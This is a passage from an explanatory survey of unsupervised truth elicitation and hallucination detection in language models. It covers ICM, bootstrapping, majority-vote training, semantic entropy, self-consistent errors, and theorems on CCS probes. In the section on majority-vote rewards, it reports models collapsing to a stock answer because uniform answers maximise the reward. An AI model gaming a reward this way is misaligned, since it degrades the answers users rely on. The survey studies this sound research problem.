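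For Alpaca, the human labels used for training came from one annotator per item, while the labels used for grading were the majority vote of four. ICM therefore did better than individual crowd workers at predicting what a group of people would say, which is useful but different from exceeding human judgement. On TruthfulQA, some of ICM's accuracy may come from a flaw in how the dataset groups its answers.

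In another test, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but with errors placed at random. Models learned less from these than from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the wrong labels follow some pattern, and nobody would find them by looking for labels that seem out of place.

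### Training an assistant

The most ambitious experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers so that training can favour high-scoring ones. Reward models normally learn from human judgements of which of two answers is better. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on ICM's labels and another on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses in production, then used each to train an assistant from the same base model.

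Another reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants' answers to a standard set of prompts. The two did equally well on average. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and its scores rose faster during training, but it did worse on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that human labels are particularly good in those subjects, where answers are clearly right or wrong. The comparison measures how highly Anthropic's reward model scores the assistants' answers, so it doesn't directly show that they were equally truthful.

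The reward model results show more clearly where human labels still help. With 5,000 pairs of answers, reward models trained on ICM's labels did slightly better than those trained on human labels when built on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average when built on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were near chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM beat training on only 512 human labels with both models. ICM can only draw out what a base model already represents, so it can't supply a distinction that the model lacks or doesn't connect with the task, such as a personal preference for poems that mention the sun.

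The assistant's training data also required a change to the algorithm. Wen, Ankner and colleagues explain in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account on Anthropic's blog, that ICM does not work with long inputs because it has to fit many examples into one prompt. The version for long inputs first labels everything with the untrained model and splits the data into several parts. It then relabels each part using a copy of the model trained on the other parts' labels. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the most confident one and changes the rest to match. After several rounds, the labels should have become easier to predict from one another. This version doesn't compute the full score or reject any labels.

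### How much do simpler methods achieve?

It is therefore unclear whether ICM needs its elaborate search. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the same four datasets to test methods that take little compute and each use only some of ICM's components.

The cheapest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random. This sounds useless, but even wrongly labelled examples show the model what the items look like and what form an answer should take. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of what correctly labelled examples achieved. Four random examples raised accuracy by about 10 points in mathematics and 13 on TruthfulQA. To compare tasks, Shrivastava and colleagues calculated how much of the available gain each method captures:

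share of gap recovered = (method − no examples) / (ground-truth labels − no examples)

If a model is right 50% of the time without examples, 70% with many correctly labelled examples and 64% with another method, that method recovers 70% of the 20-point gap. Prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Models trained on the predictions from these prompts, with the labels updated during training, recovered 62% to 96% of the gain from training on ground-truth labels.

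The researchers then tried the consistency rules alone. If several solutions to a problem had different final answers, they marked only the model's most confident choice as true. Training on labels corrected in this way, with no examples in the prompt, nearly matched training on ground-truth labels in mathematics and on Alpaca, but not on TruthfulQA. The correction needs several candidate answers to each question. A user may have only one, so the researchers applied it to the training data but not to the final test.

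The third method is bootstrapping, or repeated self-labelling. The model first labels the items without any examples. It then labels them again using a prompt with eight of these labelled items as examples, and the better labels go into a longer prompt. In mathematics, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels and 68% with ground-truth labels, and closing much of that gap took at least two rounds of bootstrapping. Further rounds added one or two points at most. Choosing only the most confident labels for the next round helped on TruthfulQA at first but made little difference after more rounds. Shrivastava and colleagues count bootstrapping among the most useful parts of ICM.

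These results make ICM's accuracy look less remarkable, because much of it could be achieved by showing the model a few examples. The starting point in the original comparison may also have been too low. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space, which led the model to predict a number instead of a word. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without any examples and about 78% with ground-truth labels, whereas the original work reported roughly 65% without examples. That leaves only about three points for any method to gain. The model still clearly outperforms the human annotators on this task, with little need for ICM.

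*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theoretical reason why bootstrapping and ICM should give similar results. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂, item 1) + log p(y₃ | x₃, items 1 and 2) + …

Each answer here depends only on the earlier ones, whereas in ICM's sum each label depends on all the others. The paper treats ICM as a two-way variant of this quantity and simple bootstrapping as an approximate way to increase it. It also proves that, when learning combines a few known answers with a preference for coherent ones, the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from measuring coherence with the model closest to the process that produces correct answers. A pretrained language model is usually the closest one available. The theorem assumes that some answers are known, and the paper offers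 only a conjecture about when coherence alone would be enough. If a model has absorbed a widespread error, its predictions on that subject are not close to the correct answers, so the guarantee is weak where people would most want it.

### Larger datasets, reproduction and cost

Because unlabelled data is plentiful, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their mathematics and Alpaca experiments with more than ten times as many training items. Models trained on ground-truth labels improved by about 10 points. Most of the label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% after one or two passes through the data. This happened when the model kept producing new labels during training. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still gave no benefit. The researchers did not test ICM itself at this size, so its near-tie with ground-truth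 labels has been shown only for training sets of up to about 2,600 items.

They failed to reproduce ICM's results, even though they ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed were the original ones. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Without ground-truth labels, a user would not have known that anything was wrong or when to stop the search for the best accuracy. Other researchers told the team that they had run into similar problems.

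The search also takes a lot of computation. To score a set of n labelled items, the model must process one prompt per item, and ICM computes a new score whenever it considers another label. Labelling n items therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 items and 500,000 for 1,000 items. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and four high-end graphics processors, 256 items took hours. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes, because its computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. Canavan and colleagues use bootstrapping in their later tests and describe its labels as about as accurate as ICM's.

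Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had more success with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, they applied it to 2,024 everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators at least 81% of the time for all four base models they tried. On a second collection, ICM raised the agreement of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% for common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% for utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are. So the method can work outside the group that invented it, though agreement with common opinion is probably the easiest thing to elicit from a model trained on what people write. A third test counted how often a model failed to affirm that some group of people has a basic right. ICM cut such failures from 12% to 4%, but this result is less informative because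 labelling every statement "True" would have produced no failures.

### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to training models to solve problems. A model answered each problem 64 times, and its most common answer became the provisional label. Attempts that matched the label received a reward of 1 and the others 0, and training made the rewarded attempts more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after training on those same problems without their answers. Most other models gained less, and the same Qwen model got slightly worse on a set of graduate-level science questions, falling from 29.1% to 27.7%.

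A model can earn the maximum of this reward by giving the same answer to everything, as it can with mutual predictability when there is no penalty. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues saw this happen on a set of about 17,000 problems. Training on majority votes at first kept up with training on correct answers, but performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated until the model produced nearly random text followed by one stock answer that hardly depended on the question. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tried many settings to prevent such a collapse, but even the most stable ones only delayed it to about 1,000 steps. Dataset size made more difference. Training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for the full 600 steps of that experiment, while training on 512 or more led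 to collapse. He and colleagues also proved that, if the most common answer to a question stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are much more common on harder problems, so the risk of reinforcing a wrong answer is greater there.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how training on majority votes can improve a model's answers even when some of the votes are wrong. Each training step combines the adjustments from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Correct labels push the model in a common direction, while wrong labels largely cancel out if they push in unrelated directions. To test this, the researchers compared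 the direction of the training step under faulty rewards with its direction under correct ones, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the figure at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule made the step point slightly the wrong way. Majority votes scored 0.997, so their errors behaved like random ones.

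Training on correct answers still worked much better. After 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers had raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to do worst where the model makes the same error on many questions, as with a common misconception.

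## What do repeated answers reveal, and which errors do they miss?

Majority voting turns a model's repeated answers into training labels, but users can also compare repeated answers to spot ones that may be wrong. Chatbots normally pick each token at random from the more likely ones, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If the model has learned a fact well, one answer has most of the probability and the repetitions agree; otherwise, several plausible answers share the probability and the repetitions differ.

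Detectors based on repeated answers measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary. They need no labels to decide which scores indicate falsehood, because they assume that inconsistent answers are probably false. This works when errors come from guessing, but it misses errors that a model repeats every time.

### Checking a long answer against fresh ones

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to whole passages. Their method draws 20 more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the model's main answer with each of them. They tried five ways of comparing, including word counts. The best was asking a language model whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average across the 20 answers. If 15 of 20 new biographies don't support the claim that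 someone was born in Leeds and the other five do, that claim scores 0.75. The method needs only text, so it also works on models whose probabilities and activations are not public.

To test SelfCheckGPT, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences had an error, so a detector that flagged sentences at random would be right about that often. Averaged over all cut-offs, 93% of the sentences SelfCheckGPT flagged had an error. The figure was 83% for a detector based on the average probability of the words in a sentence, and 88% for one based on the lowest.

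Using four fresh answers instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the fresh answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. Comparing a model's answers with each other was therefore a decent substitute for comparing them with an outside reference, at least for a model that often fabricated facts.

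### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring the spread over meanings. Semantic entropy takes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question, normally ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A language model judges the entailment.
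3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy.

The formula is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. A simpler version, which needs no access to the model's probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group instead.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. If all ten answers mean the same city, the entropy is 0, whether that city is Canberra, which is correct, or Sydney, which is wrong.

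The method can also fail to group answers that agree. A model that was asked when a British television company launched its digital service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe trained on labelled questions. Semantic entropy beat the probe even though it uses no labels, but the conditions suited it because the researchers withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, partly to induce more guessing.

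They aimed to detect "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say that semantic entropy does not help with errors that training has made systematic, such as common misconceptions.

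### Measuring spread in the activations

EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, avoids the grouping step by comparing the answers' activations. It draws ten answers and records the activations at the last token of each one, in a middle layer. It then builds a 10 × 10 table of how strongly the activations of each pair of answers vary together, called a covariance matrix. The score is

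E = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

where K is the number of answers and λ₁ to λ_K are the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how much the answers spread out along independent directions. The method adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue so that the logarithm always exists. If all ten answers have the same activations, nine of the ten eigenvalues stay at this minimum and the score is very low. If the answers point in different directions, more eigenvalues are large and the score rises.

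On three small models, EigenScore beat a measure of word overlap between answers by up to 8.9 percentage points of AUROC. But on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the plain probability of the answer did best. Chen and colleagues recognized that their score would miss errors that the model repeated. They noticed extreme values among the activations near the end of the model, suspected that these made it overconfident, and clipped the highest and lowest 0.2% while it generated its answers. This can help only if the model then varies its wrong answers more than its right ones.

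### Two cheaper signals

Drawing ten answers costs about ten times as much as drawing one. Sequence probability uses only the original answer. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each of the answer's N tokens:

(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Averaging instead of adding keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A low average suggests an error, but it may also mean that the model could have worded the same correct answer in many ways.

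The other method that takes little compute is to show the model the question and a proposed answer, then ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "A". Farquhar and colleagues tested a stronger version whose prompt also included the model's other sampled answers and up to 20 examples with correct verdicts. It scored 0.698, well below semantic entropy, even though it used labels.

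### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how all these approaches perform on repeated mistakes. They recorded the model's most likely answer to a question, then drew 15 more with moderate randomness. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any differed. This definition of self-consistency is strict, since a model that gives Australia's capital as "Sydney" 15 times and "Canberra" once makes an inconsistent error.

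Among nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They made about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more, so these errors made up a larger share of their total.

The researchers then built two test sets for each model and dataset, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and one in which all were inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of errors as each other, and the same number of correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, followed by the range over four models and both datasets.

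| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Range, inconsistent | Range, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), without examples | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Labelled probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
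| Labelled probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best label-free method on inconsistent errors in every case, but no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. The second result follows almost directly from the definition. The model's answer never varied on self-consistent errors, so their entropy is close to zero, but it did vary on some of the questions the model answered correctly. The detector therefore tends to rank self-consistent errors as slightly less likely to be wrong than correct answers, which is why several scores are below 0.5.

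The table's results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition of these errors doesn't guarantee that those detectors will fail. P(True) held up better than semantic entropy in seven of the eight comparisons. Even probes trained on correct labels lost 0.06 to 0.18 in accuracy. The activations evidently contain some information about these errors, but less than about inconsistent ones, so we shouldn't expect a label-free probe to find all of them either. Tan and colleagues also found that different models rarely share these errors, so a second model is a useful check.

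### When does instability track error?

How much this matters depends on what share of the errors are self-consistent, meaning that the model repeats the same wrong answer. If the correct answers stay the same, the AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. Based on the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, but only 0.63 if three fifths were. A published score therefore depends heavily on the questions and the model.

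Estimates of the proportion of errors that models repeat consistently vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), which proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave word-for-word identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on questions about Wikipedia passages. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of one category of errors by assistant models persisted across ten repetitions. For answers to which the models in that paper gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. A measure of how the last layer spread the remaining probability over other words had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, so some uncertainty was still detectable without repetition.

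Whether repeated answers reveal an error also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts and found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted, as one would expect, since its questions are designed around popular myths. Errors on a set of medical questions were much more random, which suggests that the models were often guessing. Instability is therefore a reasonable guide to errors about obscure details that a model has hardly encountered, such as the dates in a minor figure's biography, but a poor guide to common misconceptions.

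Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes the pattern of errors. To study the effect, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so that everything else about the model stayed the same. Each model answered every problem in five sets of mathematics and science questions eight times. For each problem, the study computed the probability that two wrong answers picked at random were the same:

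C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number of times answer a appears among them. If five wrong answers split three to two, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's figure rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase was almost as large when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. This suggests that the increase didn't occur mainly because a reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong and the remaining ones are harder.

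Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users therefore see fewer errors, but repeated answers are more likely to agree on the errors that remain. In the smaller model, a high sequence probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. Without labels, nobody could have known whether a high score meant that an answer was more likely to be right or wrong.

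Agreement can also come from the format of the question. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the original agreement had come from the positions of the options.

### What the detectors respond to

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of factual questions. To classify each error, they asked the question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. An error is recoverable if any attempt produces the right answer. It counts as expressed uncertainty if no attempt does but the model says at least once that it is unsure. It is persistent if the model is always wrong and never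 says it is unsure.

(The researchers call persistent errors "confabulations", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for arbitrary ones. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so readers should check which meaning a study intends.)

They sorted the errors twice, the second time with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the average results of the seven uncertainty-based detectors. In each cell, the first figure is without that instruction and the second is with it.

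| Type of error | Share of errors | Average detector score | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 36% → 4% | 0.54 → 0.42 | 34% → 50% |
| Recoverable | 62% → 64% | 0.43 → 0.42 | 36% → 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% → 32% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 23% → 31% |

Most of the persistent errors moved to the bottom row once the model was allowed to answer "I don't know". The detectors gave that row their highest scores and missed half of the few remaining persistent errors. Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly measure expressed uncertainty, which they do not regard as hallucination, and that a detector can score well overall by detecting that uncertainty.

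That conclusion is a little harsh. The "expressed uncertainty" label applies to the question, but the detectors were given only the original prompt. A model could answer that prompt wrongly and without hedging, then answer "I don't know" under a different instruction, and the case would still count as expressed uncertainty. Yet flagging the original answer is a success for anyone trying to predict truth. A fairer reading is that the detectors respond to doubt that the model would express if prompted to, and do worse when it would not. This is only a tendency, and some methods did far better than others. The miss rate for the remaining persistent errors had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across the seven methods.

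Persistent errors are also not always self-consistent. A model can give a different wrong answer to every paraphrase, and semantic entropy may well catch that. This may be why persistent errors scored higher than recoverable ones in the first sorting. Among the uncertainty-based methods, detectors that used the model's internal states were the best at finding persistent errors, and those that relied on its stated confidence were the worst.

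### The limits of a model's own output

Suppose that a model gives 95% probability to one answer on each of two questions, and spreads the other 5% in the same way. One answer is right and the other is wrong. Any score computed only from these probabilities will be the same for both questions, however clever the formula. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, develops this point by comparing a model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

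δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. Averaged over the tokens that the model might choose, the square of the disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens. Risk depends on the oracle's probabilities, so nobody can calculate it from the model's output alone. The formula is a standard identity and does not show how often detectors fail, which depends on whether the model's own uncertainty is high when the disagreement is large.

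In long answers, a model's uncertainty becomes a poorer guide to its errors after a false statement. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write free-form answers and used another model with web search as an oracle to check each claim. At the first false claim, both the model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the oracle rose sharply. The uncertainty halved within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. By then the model was continuing text that included the false claim, and fluent text is easy to continue whether or not it is true.

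Semantic entropy followed the same pattern. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the signal was weaker where most of the errors were. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't measure how well semantic entropy would separate them from true ones. Chakrabarti says that the study is not a head-to-head test of detectors.

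### Gradient sensitivity as a remedy

If a model repeats an error as consistently as a fact it knows well, a detector needs another signal to tell them apart. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, examine how sensitive the model's answer is to small disturbances. They hypothesize that a fact learned from many different texts depends on many of the model's weights, so small changes hardly affect it. An error memorized from a few odd texts should be more fragile, even if the model repeats it every time.

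The method first picks out the name in the model's answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". It then computes the gradient, a list of how strongly and in which direction each weight in the model's last block would affect the probability of that name. Next it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. If g is the first gradient and g′ the second, the score is

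S = ‖g‖ · [1 − cos(g, g′)]

The first factor is the length of the original gradient. The second is 0 if the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and 1 if the new direction is unrelated to the old one. A high score suggests an error. The researchers also measured the fragility directly, which takes much more computation. The measured fragility correlated well with the score (0.855) and was on average 2.5 times as high for repeated errors as for facts.

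Liew and colleagues tested gradient sensitivity on repeated errors by drawing five answers to each question and keeping only the questions on which the model was highly consistent, whether right or wrong. Across two Llama models and three question sets, gradient sensitivity had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It had the highest AUROC in all six cases, but its lead over the next best method ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.12. The test was also easier than that of Tan and colleagues, because some questions must still have had answers that differed in meaning. If the answers to every question had all meant the same thing, semantic entropy would have been zero throughout and its AUROC exactly 0.5.

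According to the paper, the amount of noise hardly matters, but its results for one model on one question set range from 0.69 to 0.80 as the noise changes. A user without labels would not know which amount to choose. The method also needs access to the model's weights and works only for answers that contain a name or similar item. It may also flag rare facts, since a model can memorize those from a few texts too.

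Popular misconceptions could cause the opposite problem. Thousands of different texts repeat the myth about cracking knuckles, so by the paper's reasoning a model should repeat it as consistently as a fact. The researchers used questions from trivia, reading comprehension, web searches and arithmetic, none of which focuses on such myths.

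## Does consistency single out truth, and can labels be dispensed with?

A popular misconception can pass most of the checks described so far, because a model may repeat it every time, give it a high probability and reject its negation. Two sets of theorems bear on whether this is a fault of particular detectors or a limit on what any detector can do without labels. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* proves that every possible labelling of a set of questions, true or not, satisfies the consistency that CCS looks for. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study an idealized detector that learns only from true statements, and prove that it usually can't determine whether a model ever produces a false one.

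### Every labelling can be consistent

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few properties of a text besides its truth would follow the rules of negation. The first theorem shows that every yes-or-no property of the questions also follows these rules, as far as the CCS loss can measure.

The proof is short. Choose any labelling h, which gives each question q either a 1 or a 0. Then build a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each question the probability h(q) and the "No" text the probability 1 − h(q). The consistency loss is

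[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

One of the two probabilities is always 0, because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so the confidence loss is 0 as well. Both losses are squares and can't be negative, which means that no probe can do better. The probe's answer to the question is

½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

This is the labelling we started with. Nothing in the proof depends on whether h has anything to do with truth.

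The table applies it to four questions. The first labelling is correct. The second records only whether a question comes in the first half of the list. Each cell gives the probability of the "Yes" text, then that of the "No" text.

| Question | True labelling (1, 0, 1, 0) | Arbitrary labelling (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Is the Thames longer than the Nile? | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
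| Is 7 a prime number? | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total CCS loss | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

In every row, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both probes reach the lowest possible loss. A probe that produced any of the 16 possible labellings of these questions would do the same. One of those labellings is the exact reverse of the truth, so CCS needs a separate step to decide which of the probe's two answers means "true". For 100 questions, there are about 10³⁰ possible labellings.

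Adding more logical rules can reveal mistakes in a set of answers, but it can't identify which consistent set is true. Take two unrelated claims, A and B, and a third claim, "A and B". Three claims have eight possible labellings, and the rule for "and" eliminates four of them, leaving one for each combination of answers to A and B. Adding "A or B" or "neither A nor B" wouldn't reduce that number, because the answers to A and B already settle every claim built from them. In general, n unrelated claims leave 2ⁿ consistent labellings, however many logical rules we add.

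Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, also doubt, on philosophical grounds, that coherence alone can isolate truth, because other properties of sentences are coherent too. For example, if most people believe a claim, most people don't believe its negation, so "most people believe this" follows nearly the same rules as "this is true". They also found that CCS probes failed on negated versions of statements, even when the training data included negated statements.

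The theorem covers only the CCS loss. Internal coherence maximization also uses logical rules, but most of its score comes from how well the model predicts each label from the others, which depends on the model as well as on logic. A labelling as arbitrary as "first half of the list" would probably score badly by that measure.

### Why the second theorem needs a different loss

Real probes never reach a loss of zero, because that would require outputs of exactly 0 or 1, and the squashing function σ only approaches those values. The second theorem shows that for any probe and any labelling, another probe produces that labelling with exactly the same loss. The theorem therefore rules out a general argument that a probe for truth would get closer to zero than its rivals.

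To build it, go through the questions one at a time. Where the original probe already gives the desired answer, change nothing. Where it doesn't, replace both probabilities by their distances from 1. If the probe gave the two texts 0.9 and 0.2, the new values are 0.1 and 0.8. The average that decides the answer goes from 0.85 to 0.15, so a "yes" becomes a "no". The consistency loss stays the same, since 0.9 + 0.2 exceeds 1 by as much as 0.1 + 0.8 falls short of it. (An average of exactly 0.5 is an exception that the proof overlooks, because it stays at 0.5 after the swap.)

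The swap would change the original confidence loss, because that loss favours probabilities near 0. The theorem therefore uses a symmetrised version, which takes the two probabilities and their distances from 1 and squares the smallest of these four numbers. The swap only reorders the numbers, so the smallest stays the same, and the total loss in the example stays at 0.02.

This correction doesn't remove anything that helped CCS find truth. For a probe that gives every text the same probability, the original CCS loss is lowest at a probability of 0.4, where it equals 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. At 0.6 it is 0.40. The symmetrised loss is 0.20 at both probabilities.

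### What can a linear probe express?

Both theorems show that certain probes exist, but *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* acknowledges that they don't show that training would find these probes or that they could be linear. A probe that can treat each question separately, such as a lookup table, can make the swap by reversing its answers to questions 2 and 3 without changing the others. A linear probe applies the same weights to every text, so adjusting them to reverse those two answers can also change the others.

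How much freedom a linear probe has depends on the number of training questions. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe the goal of linear CCS geometrically. The probe divides activation space with a flat boundary that should pass midway between the two texts of each pair. This means the scores before squeezing should satisfy s⁻ = −s⁺ for every question. The sign of s⁺ then gives the answer.

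Suppose there are N training questions and the model has D activations at the chosen layer. Each question sets two conditions, one for s⁺ and one for s⁻, and the probe has D weights with which to meet them. Subtracting the group averages makes each group's activations sum to zero, so the last text in each group adds no new condition. That leaves 2(N − 1) conditions. As long as

2(N − 1) ≤ D

and the remaining activations are linearly independent (meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others), ordinary linear algebra provides weights that fit almost any labelling. Multiplying the weights by a large number then pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 and the loss towards zero. The only labellings out of reach are those that give every question the same answer. Over the training questions, the differences s⁺ − s⁻ add up to zero, so they can't all be positive or all be negative.

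The activations of UnifiedQA have 1,024 dimensions and those of GPT-J have 4,096. By this count, a linear probe could fit nearly any labelling of up to 513 training questions with UnifiedQA and 2,049 with GPT-J. The theorems therefore apply to linear probes trained on small datasets, but with much larger datasets a linear probe can match only labellings that follow some pattern in the activations. Truth may well be such a pattern, while being in the first half of the list almost certainly isn't.

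Even on a small dataset, training may not end up at an arbitrary labelling, because fitting one usually requires large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* found that in practice CCS gives similar answers to the top principal component, which suggests that it tends towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. A method's "inductive biases" are whatever leads it to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. The theorems show that if CCS finds truth, it does so because of its inductive biases, since its loss can't distinguish truth from any other property. These biases can also lead it to a different property that stands out more, as happened in experiments with deliberately added distractions.

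### Many directions, similar answers

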